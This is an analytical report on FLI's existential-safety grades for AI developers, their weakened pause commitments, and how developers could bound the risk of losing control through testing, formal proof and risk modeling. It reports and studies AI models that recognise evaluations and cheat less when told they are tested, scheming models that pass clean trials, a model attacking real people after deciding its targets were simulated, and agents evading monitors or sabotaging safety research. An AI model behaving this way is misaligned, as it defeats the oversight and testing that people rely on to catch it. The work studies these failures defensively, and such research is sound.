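Meta has the strongest evidence of the six. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* names loss of control as one of three areas of catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta describes two scenarios in which critical controls fail. It also mentions concerns such as models copying themselves, but does not promise to test for them. Meta says it will regularly assess the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally and, where appropriate, report to the authorities.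 The reviewers welcomed this as a start.

Z.ai is harder to judge because outsiders cannot check its strategy. It told FLI that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but has not published it because the field is moving fast and solutions are uncertain. It also said that its safeguards for internal use include keeping logs for at least 30 days, analyzing every interaction for abnormal activity and editing suspicious outputs as they appear. This description is more specific than Google DeepMind's conditional promise. FLI passed the answers on to reviewers but recorded that Z.ai has no public monitoring plan.

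xAI published a risk policy in August 2025 that includes a commitment to shut a system down completely until the company has a more targeted response. FLI found no sign of progress since then, and xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time. For Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, FLI found neither a strategy nor a monitoring plan. Their evidence consists of four papers from Alibaba Cloud and the fact that all three let anyone download their models. DeepSeek also releases snapshots from partway through training, which researchers can use to study how a model develops.

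### What the paper counts leave out

Anthropic's count rose from 7 papers in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Google DeepMind's fell from 13 to 11 to 9 over the same years. In the first five months of 2026, Anthropic published 8 and Google DeepMind published 7, so Google DeepMind may well reverse its decline.

These numbers don't measure how hard a company is trying. Forty papers would be a huge effort for a small laboratory but a modest one for a company of Google's size, and FLI does not compare them with the company's other research. The numbers also don't indicate whether a company uses its results. It could publish a good method for catching a deceptive model and still train its own models without it. The numbers leave out work that a company keeps private, even if that work protects the company's own systems.

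The counts also depend on who decides which papers are "plausibly helpful" against large-scale risks. FLI took over the counting from Zach Stein-Perlman after July 2025. That change could explain a difference of two or three papers between years, but not the gap between OpenAI's 28 and Meta's 9, which is too large.

Even so, the counts don't put the leaders in order. Google DeepMind has 12 more papers than OpenAI and a lower grade.

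### The promises to pause

A pause commitment is a company's promise to stop developing or deploying AI if it cannot meet its own safety requirements. It matters here because the strategy indicator asks for clear criteria for halting. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. (FLI reports this comment under safety frameworks, where Anthropic still received a B-, so it is unclear how much the retreat lowered its existential safety grade.)

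Anthropic's change is the clearest. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing whenever its ability to build larger models outpaced its safety procedures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level of capability to keep risk acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promises to meet such a standard regardless of what its rivals do. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

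FLI told reviewers that Anthropic now commits "only" to delay while it has a significant lead. That is incomplete. Anthropic lists two situations in which it would delay its most capable models, meaning roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
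- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

FLI left out the second, but neither covers the case that worries the reviewers most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case.

In April 2026, before FLI's cut-off, Anthropic added that it might consider pausing in other cases too. The full sentence is in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarifications, and a promise to consider pausing does not commit the company to pause. FLI's summary was too harsh in its details but right about the direction.

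The case against OpenAI is weaker. FLI contrasts OpenAI's current policy with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which allowed OpenAI to deploy only models with a risk score of "medium" or below. That score measured the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could have released a dangerous model if the safeguards worked well enough. It can do much the same under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The 2025 version also still commits OpenAI to stop further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement until it has specified adequate safeguards.

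FLI also quotes OpenAI's warning, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. FLI omits the next sentence, which sets conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are much stricter than the quotation suggests, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

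OpenAI soon had to put its policy into practice, though too late to affect the Summer 2026 grades. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The pause was partial, since some Astra training continued under the new controls. OpenAI acted partly in response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and did not wait for its competitors to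 pause too.

FLI traces the wording on pausing through four versions of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company dates from May 2024 to April 2026. In the first, the company "would" pause development or deployment if it reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards ready. In the second, its response "may involve" a pause. FLI gives page numbers for both passages and reports that the two later versions contain no such commitment. Without one, the company's own judgment matters more. The newest version includes earlier warning levels for some capabilities, and an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

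Meta's rule for models at its most dangerous level used to be "Stop." FLI reports that Meta has changed this to "Develop with Mitigations," and has changed the rule for the next level down from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." Meta describes the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous." Both accounts could be accurate, since Meta now examines more kinds of risk but has softened its commitments on the worst ones.

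FLI notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since expressed support for slowing or pausing AI development. They would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

### The reviewers' objections

Several reviewers accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing towards recursive self-improvement," in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. They feared an irreversible loss of control, and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate."

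Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is the best defense of staying in the race, but every company can use it, including the careless ones. OpenAI can add that it has set a limit in advance. Its Preparedness Framework counts self-improvement as Critical if AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt until it had specified safeguards. But Anthropic's own policy gives the reviewers some support. Anthropic warns that at this stage AI systems might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. That would make it hard for a company to know when to stop.

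Another reviewer objected to interpretability as a main safety strategy, arguing that "detection is not prevention." A tool that reveals a model's hidden aims does not remove them. The reviewer added that finding "most" problems is not enough, and that looking inside a model does not account for the setting in which people use it.

Detection can lead to prevention if someone acts on the alarm in time. Under its August rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears in its monitoring. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would stop a slow attempt to sabotage research, but it might not stop a fast cyberattack, which is where the reviewer's point is strongest. Bowman's overlapping tests partly answer the complaint about "most" problems, because a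 second test may catch what the first missed. The second test helps much less if a deceptive model can fool both in the same way.

The complaint about ignoring the setting is less convincing, because none of the three leaders relies on interpretability alone. Google DeepMind's agenda includes securing the system around the model, and in 2025 its interpretability team decided to stop trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and to look for partial methods that work on practical tasks.

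One reviewer considered alignment itself inadequate as a main strategy. The reviewer attributed the largest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, to models that are arguably too well aligned, since they flatter vulnerable users and obey malicious ones. But in the usual sense of the word, a chatbot that encourages suicide is badly aligned, and better alignment research should help. The reviewer has a stronger case on cyberattacks. A model that helps a hacker does exactly what its user intends, so the developer also needs limits on what it will do and for whom.

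The last technical objection concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a company reads the reasoning a model writes while it works on a task. A reviewer dismissed it as "an untrustworthy post-hoc fine-tuning method" that companies present as a view of the model's real thinking. The worry is fair, because training can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid this by not rewarding or punishing that reasoning. It told FLI that it had accidentally rewarded or punished reasoning in some released models, had fixed the fault, and had found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Its monitors also read an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs, so they do not depend entirely on the reasoning being accurate.

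The reviewers said less about the companies that got an F, mostly that they showed little engagement or had no credible strategy. In its recommendations to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, FLI quotes the judgment that leaving everything to the government amounts to "complete passivity." FLI found only broad policy guidance on this subject in China and no binding rules, which weakens any defense that Chinese firms answer to regulators more than to voluntary pledges. The word "complete" is unfair to Z.ai, though, if its account of its internal safeguards is accurate, and FLI itself credits the company with some proactive safety research.

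### How the reasons have changed

In 2024 the published complaints, from Krueger and Russell, were mainly about what was missing: a strategy and a quantitative guarantee.

The reasons were similar a year later. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), FLI's press release for the Winter 2025 edition, reports that reviewers found no robust strategy at any company for controlling systems smarter than people. This time Russell put a figure on the risk he would accept, and he complained that the companies admit risks as high as one in three. Cumming also mentions that the head of Z.ai, which got an F in that edition, had just signed a call to ban superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support.

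The Summer 2026 reviewers still found no explicit strategy. FLI's account of their comments now includes criticism of specific research methods and emphasizes broken promises. FLI selects and summarizes the comments, so the change may partly reflect what it chose to publish. If the reviewers do doubt interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring as strategies, the leading companies will need more than another year of papers on these subjects to convince them.

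### What separates a D+ from an F

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all offer mentoring and funding to outside researchers, and FLI found neither at any of the other six companies. The three have also written agendas for making AGI safe and published at least 28 safety papers each, compared with 9 or fewer for each of the others. These differences fit the reason FLI gave for scoring the three higher.

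Other evidence matches the grades less closely. Meta and Z.ai both described some oversight of internal use but still got an F. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral released model weights and also got an F. All three leaders had weakened their promises to pause, while xAI had a written shutdown commitment and got an F. The column for quantitative bounds is identical for all nine companies, so it cannot explain any difference in their grades.

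The evidence does not explain the smaller gap between OpenAI's D+ and Google DeepMind's D well either. OpenAI may have scored higher because it had a working monitor, while Google DeepMind had made a conditional promise. One reviewer's grade could also have made the difference.

The reviewers do not seem to have applied the grading scale literally. Adding to catastrophic risk is grounds for an F on that scale. FLI told the reviewers that Anthropic had arguably become the leading driver of the race to superintelligence, and several reviewers accused Anthropic and OpenAI of risking an irreversible loss of control. Yet on average they gave each company a D+, the highest grade in the domain. A D+ is therefore fairly good evidence that a company has contributed more than Meta to the study of the problem, but much weaker evidence that it is better prepared to control a superintelligent system.

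## How a developer could produce a quantitative bound

To fill FLI's column, a developer would need a number and a supporting argument. The developer could test the system many times, prove mathematically that it stays within set limits, or estimate the probability of every step that leads to a disaster. Engineers use versions of all three methods on aircraft and nuclear reactors, but each is harder to apply to AI, for different reasons.

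### The parts of a bound

Suppose a developer wants to bound the chance that a coding agent its staff use will evade the software that monitors it. A usable statement of this bound has six parts.

| Part | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The agent works for an hour or more without leaving any record | Otherwise the developer could decide afterward what counts |
| Period | One year | The risk grows with use |
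| Conditions | Internal use, with the agent's present tools and permissions | A new tool could open a new way to fail |
| Probability | At most 1 in 1,000 | This is the limit itself |
| Confidence | 95 percent | The developer may have been lucky in its tests |
| Assumptions | Nobody tampers with the logs, and the tests resemble real work | If one is false, the number may be worthless |

The risk depends heavily on the period over which it is measured. If an agent fails on each task independently with probability p, it fails at least once in n tasks with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A one-in-a-million risk per task therefore becomes a 63 percent risk over a million tasks. To meet Russell's figure of one in a hundred million per year, an agent that does a billion tasks a year would have to fail on fewer than one task in 100 quadrillion.

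Probability, which describes the system, is easy to confuse with confidence, which describes the evidence. A developer that used a method with 95 percent confidence on many systems would set the limit too low for at most about one in 20 of them.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Federal Aviation Administration requirement that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. Like Russell's figure, this is a limit on acceptable risk, and the manufacturer has to show that its aircraft meets it. An AI developer would first have to define the failure, and it is harder to say exactly when people have lost control of an AI system than when an aircraft can no longer land safely.

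Developers are most likely to leave out the assumptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that researchers bluntly state the limits of every result. It also recommends the much harder step of estimating the risk that they have missed a plausible failure.

### Testing

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with the same unknown probability p. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the developer sees no failures in n trials, it can choose a threshold, such as 5 percent, and solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 to get an upper limit on p. If p were above that limit, the chance of n passes in a row would be less than 5 percent.

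Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. A thousand trials without a failure give a limit of 0.3 percent, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million such trials. At 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. A single failure raises the 95 percent limit to about 4.7/n.

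If an autonomous car drives a million miles without help from its test driver, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is three failures per million miles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses this example but infers that the rate is probably below one per million miles. A car with exactly that rate would have a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

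For very small risks, the number of trials needed becomes impractically large. By the same rule, Russell's figure would take about 300 million years of failure-free operation, totaled across all copies of the system. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), does this kind of calculation for software that controls aircraft and reactors. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, one copy would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

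Butler and Finelli also examined ways to shorten the wait, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

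Testing looks more practical when each trial is fast. If a system receives one input a month in use, but engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, it could reach the same standard after 16 days of testing. AI developers benefit from this more than aircraft makers do, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once on short simulated tasks. A large company could run three million such trials. But someone still has to judge the results, and missing half of the failures doubles the upper limit on the failure rate. Work that takes months inside a real organization also can't be tested this quickly.

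Redundancy is another popular shortcut. If two monitors each miss one attack in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, only one attack in a million gets past both. But Butler and Finelli found no good reason to assume that separately written programs fail independently, and two AI monitors with similar training may well miss the same attacks. If the second monitor misses half of the attacks the first misses, one attack in 2,000 gets past both.

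All these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of real use, which can stop being true even if the system doesn't change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them, so accident-free miles from one year would be weak evidence of safety the next. Attackers are a worse problem, because they search for the inputs that make a system fail. OpenAI and outside testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A limit of 3/n applies only to the kind of user that the testers imitated.

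### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently in tests than in use if it can tell them apart, even imperfectly. Its failure rate in use may then differ from its failure rate in tests, and trials without failures put an upper bound only on the rate in tests.

Recent models often recognize when they are being tested. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Suppose a model like this behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test and otherwise behaves as it would in use. Only 200 of 1,000 clean trials would be informative, and the limit on its failure rate in use would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. The developer couldn't easily tell which 200, because Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions.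 If a model recognized every test, no number of clean trials would establish a limit on its failure rate in use.

Trials without a failure can even raise the estimated probability that a model is scheming. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its model is scheming and will pass every test, and a 99 percent chance that it is honest but fails one trial in 1,000 by mistake. An honest model would pass 1,000 trials in a row only 37 percent of the time, while a scheming model always would. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the developer should therefore raise its estimate of scheming from 1 percent to about 2.7 percent.

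Some evidence suggests that test awareness can make a model look better than it is. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes putting Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an artificial environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a behavior benchmark. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 against 53 percent). These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work. But if a system cheated 34 percent of the time in use and only 7 percent of the time in testing, the developer's estimate would be too low by a factor of about five.

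Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the choices of six models in safety tests at OpenAI with their choices in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose of the test shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The results therefore depended on the agent's guess about what the testers wanted.

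A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During a security evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that in simulated reruns of the situation, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. Developers therefore shouldn't dismiss a failure because the model thought the situation was fake, since it may think so again in real use.

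A statistician can correct for a bias of known size and direction, but that information is often missing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how it had changed the model's behavior. OpenAI has started to track the gap between how its models behave in tests and in use. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal use and simulated deployment alongside fixed tests.

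Tracking the gap works for failures that happen often enough to count in both settings, but nobody can measure it for a catastrophe that has occurred in neither. The closest substitute is to stage failures in a contained simulation. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) reports a score for 13 leading models that correlates strongly (0.84) with how often they fail in staged scenarios such as covert scheming or undermining other AI agents. A score like this could help a company decide which model to worry about, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the chance of a real loss of control.

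### Proof

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and far fewer did once engineers understood the theory better. Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, use this example to argue that AI developers need more than tests. They propose "guaranteed safe" AI, in which a developer uses three components to establish a limit:

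- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is a program that checks whether the AI meets the specification and produces a proof or a bound that others can audit.

One of their examples is an AI that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The specification requires the AI to reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or a toxin. The world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease. A sequence passes only if the AI can verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. More generally, the framework allows an AI to be a black box, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification.

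Each component can be strong or weak. A weak world model is a simulator that a company has trained on data and cannot inspect, and a strong one follows from the laws of physics. A specification might be a plain-English instruction that another AI interprets, or a set of formal rules that experts wrote by hand. For the verifier, Dalrymple and colleagues define 11 levels, and only the top three give strong guarantees. At the lowest of these three, the developer still searches for failures but can calculate how much it has left unsearched. At the highest, the developer has a proof short enough for a person to read and check.

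Every such guarantee depends on the world model being right. Suppose a verifier proves that the risk of a disaster is at most one in a billion if the model is right, and there is a 1 percent chance that it is wrong. The proof doesn't cover that second case, so the developer has to assume that disaster would be certain in it. The total risk is then at most 0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 1, or just over 1 percent. Proving a bound a thousand times lower would barely change that figure. The developer could lower it by showing that the system would probably be harmless even if the model were wrong, but that would require a separate argument.

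Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the case in which errors can occur at any step. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a system that provably meets its specification will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million, the guarantee is 99.9 percent for 1,000 steps but only 37 percent for a million. This is a good reason to follow their suggestions to approve a system for short periods and watch for signs that the world model no longer fits. But to show that the error rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million correct predictions in realistic conditions, so the bound would still be subject to the problems of testing.

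Critics doubt that anyone could build such a world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He says that even with the rules, a developer would rarely have good enough data about the starting conditions to prove anything strong about a real-world system. Engineers have understood these limits for decades, he writes, and he is puzzled that advocates of proof mostly dismiss them. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk that the research organization FAR.AI published, the speaker compares the biology required to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology."

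Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He expects that people will soon face much more powerful adversaries and that AI systems will become much better at mathematics, so he considers past experience a poor guide to what proof can do.

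In this framework, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Where people are too complex to predict, the model can list everything they might do without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case. But if the list includes people who do whatever an AI persuades them to do, the verifier may have to reject nearly every useful system.

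Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated takeover must predict the world well, which suggests that accurate enough world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because the AI only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while the defender's model has to cover every plan.

Their last reply is that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. That is true, and making them explicit helps, because a regulator can only challenge assumptions that are written down. But it doesn't show that a strong bound is achievable. If the assumptions are only 99 percent likely to be right, the developer can't promise a bound much below 1 percent.

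### What AI-written proofs change

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialized labor, and they hoped that AI would soon do most of it. Much of this obstacle is now gone. In 2026, AI systems have solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and proof-checking software has accepted some of the proofs.

A user doesn't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm each step. Even a scheming system could safely supply the proof, as long as people had chosen the statement to prove. This is unusually easy in mathematics, because mathematicians agree on what the statement means and the proof depends on no facts about the world. Tegmark's example in his talk *Provably Safe AI* is similar, since the definition of addition isn't in dispute. His group extracted a method of addition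 from a neural network, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved that it adds all numbers correctly.

AI can also help with the modeling by writing world models as readable programs, suggesting specifications and looking for cases where two specifications disagree. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings together with a simplified version that a verifier can analyze. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured the error that such a simplification introduces. So far this is mostly a research program.

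However, no short program can check whether a world model is true. Somebody has to compare the model with the world, and good predictions in ordinary conditions may not be enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because small errors in observation or memory can grow into unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. Letting an AI system write the world model that is supposed to keep it safe also creates a conflict of interest.

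The new proofs are therefore most useful when they depend little on how the outside world behaves. Dalrymple and colleagues mention chips with a remote kill switch and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. A company could use such proofs to block some of the ways a model could escape from the company's computers. It would still have to show that the hardware behaves as the proofs assume, and the proofs would not limit the chance that the model persuades an employee to help it.

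### Risk modeling

In risk modeling, a developer describes how a disaster could happen, divides the scenario into steps and estimates the probability of each. The first large-scale example was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Murray and colleagues have adapted the method to AI. They multiply how often a chain of events begins each year by the probability that it runs to the end and by the harm it causes if it does. For a cyberattack, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.

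The experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together, producing a spread of possible risks instead of a single figure.

An invented example shows how uncertainty grows when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. Suppose experts estimate the chance that, in a given year, a company's AI agent tries to sabotage safety research, the monitor misses the attempt, the staff fail to notice in time and the damage is irreversible. They put each of these four steps, given the ones before it, at 10 percent, with a range of 3 to 30 percent. The central estimate for the whole chain is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. The risk is about one in 1.2 million if every low figure is right and about one in 120 if every high figure is right, so a tenfold range for each step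 becomes a 10,000-fold range for the chain.

Monte Carlo simulation usually gives a narrower range, since the experts are unlikely to be too optimistic about all four steps at once. If their errors are independent, the likely range is roughly one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. But the errors may well be related. A model that is better than expected at sabotage is probably also better than expected at fooling monitors and staff. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Modeling the connections is laborious, because even ten quantities form 45 pairs.

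The most detailed application so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack by criminals and spies who use AI. For one of these, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, it compares estimates from nine cybersecurity experts with those from language models playing experts. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6 percent on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

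The range of estimates also widened in nearly all nine scenarios as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. The human experts were least certain about systems that could solve every task in the two hacking benchmarks, which no system could do when they answered. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

For example, in two scenarios the calculation implied, oddly, that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI. This removed some of the rare, very expensive attacks that had raised the average, so the risk appeared to fall partly because the estimators were overconfident.

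Loss of control is harder to model than hacking. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover it, but they have tested the method extensively only on cyberattacks, where they can start with existing crime and estimate how much AI adds. There is no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control with catastrophic results. By the exact version of the rule for clean trials, the four years without such a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release give a weak upper bound of about 53 percent on its yearly probability. Even this bound assumes that the risk has stayed constant while the models have improved enormously.

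Expert opinion can't make up for the missing data, because the experts disagree widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey in which the middle 90 percent of risk estimates from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The middle 90 percent of estimates from language models ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, but their agreement is weak evidence because the models were trained on much of the same text.

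More data would help a little. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's belief and adjust it as test results arrive. If the results are few or misleading, the answer stays close to the original belief. Analysts can also check how much the total changes when they vary one estimate, or build several models and compare them. But as Jackson and colleagues point out, analysts can't check a model of an unprecedented catastrophe against outcomes, the way insurers check flood models.

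The most serious problem for FLI's column is that showing a system is safe enough requires an upper bound on risk, and risk models tend to give a lower bound. A risk model adds up the scenarios that the modelers thought of, so the true risk is higher if they left some out. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many present methods work as lower bounds, which can show that a system is too dangerous or identify the step where a safeguard would do the most good.

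### A system more capable than any tested

For today's models, a developer can make the easier argument that the model is too weak to cause the disaster. That argument stops working as models improve. The developer then has to make claims about a system whose abilities nobody has observed, and the three methods each fail at a different point.

| Method | What it can bound | What it cannot bound for a more capable system |
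|---|---|---|
| Testing | Fairly common failures in conditions like those of the tests | Failures that require new abilities or appear only outside tests |
| Proof | Exactly defined properties of software and hardware, whatever the AI's ability | Effects on people, organizations and living things, unless the world model is right |
| Risk modeling | The risk from listed scenarios, if the estimates are right | Scenarios that nobody listed, and steps with no data |

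A bound based on testing is the most vulnerable to a jump in ability. A clean record for an older model comes from a different system, so the developer needs a theory of how behavior changes with ability before it can apply the bound to a newer model. A bound based on proof is the least vulnerable, because a lock that provably opens only with the right key will stay shut however capable the system is. But a more capable system is more likely to find a route that the proof doesn't cover.

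A developer can combine the methods by adding their bounds, because the chance that at least one of several failures happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Suppose it proves that the risk of escape through the network is at most one in a billion, finds by testing that the risk of an unnoticed attack is at most 0.3 percent, and allows 1 percent for everything it hasn't thought of. Its total is about 1.3 percent. More proofs and tests could remove the 0.3 percent, but the 1 percent is a guess. To reach Russell's figure, the developer would need evidence that the failures missing from its list have a combined chance of at most one in a hundred million. No one has yet produced that evidence through testing, proof or risk modeling for a system that acts freely in the world.

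## The risk figures that developers and evaluators publish

Companies and outside evaluators already publish many figures on how AI models misbehave, and some look like the bounds FLI wants. Anthropic comes closest, because it publishes an overall rating of the risk and the argument behind it. The other candidates are test results, limits on test results, a method for arguing that a system is safe, and the personal guesses of company leaders. To tell whether any of them is a bound, a reader has to ask which failure it covers, over what period, on what assumptions, and who outside the company checked it.

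### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment in its own models since October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible." Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) again called the risk "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview but judged it higher than before.

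| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

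The June rating first appeared as "low" in the summary of the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" on June 25 to match the body of the card. Seven weeks later, the company raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed it to the company's "increased uncertainty" after those incidents. The higher rating therefore reflects doubt about the earlier assessment as much as any measured rise in risk.

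Anthropic rates a broad category of failure. In February it described models that powerful organizations use heavily, for example to write critical code, and that exploit this access in ways that "significantly raise the risk" of a later catastrophe. The model might pursue dangerous goals all the time or only in some situations, or it might make an innocent mistake when the stakes are high. Two people could disagree about whether an event had significantly raised the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

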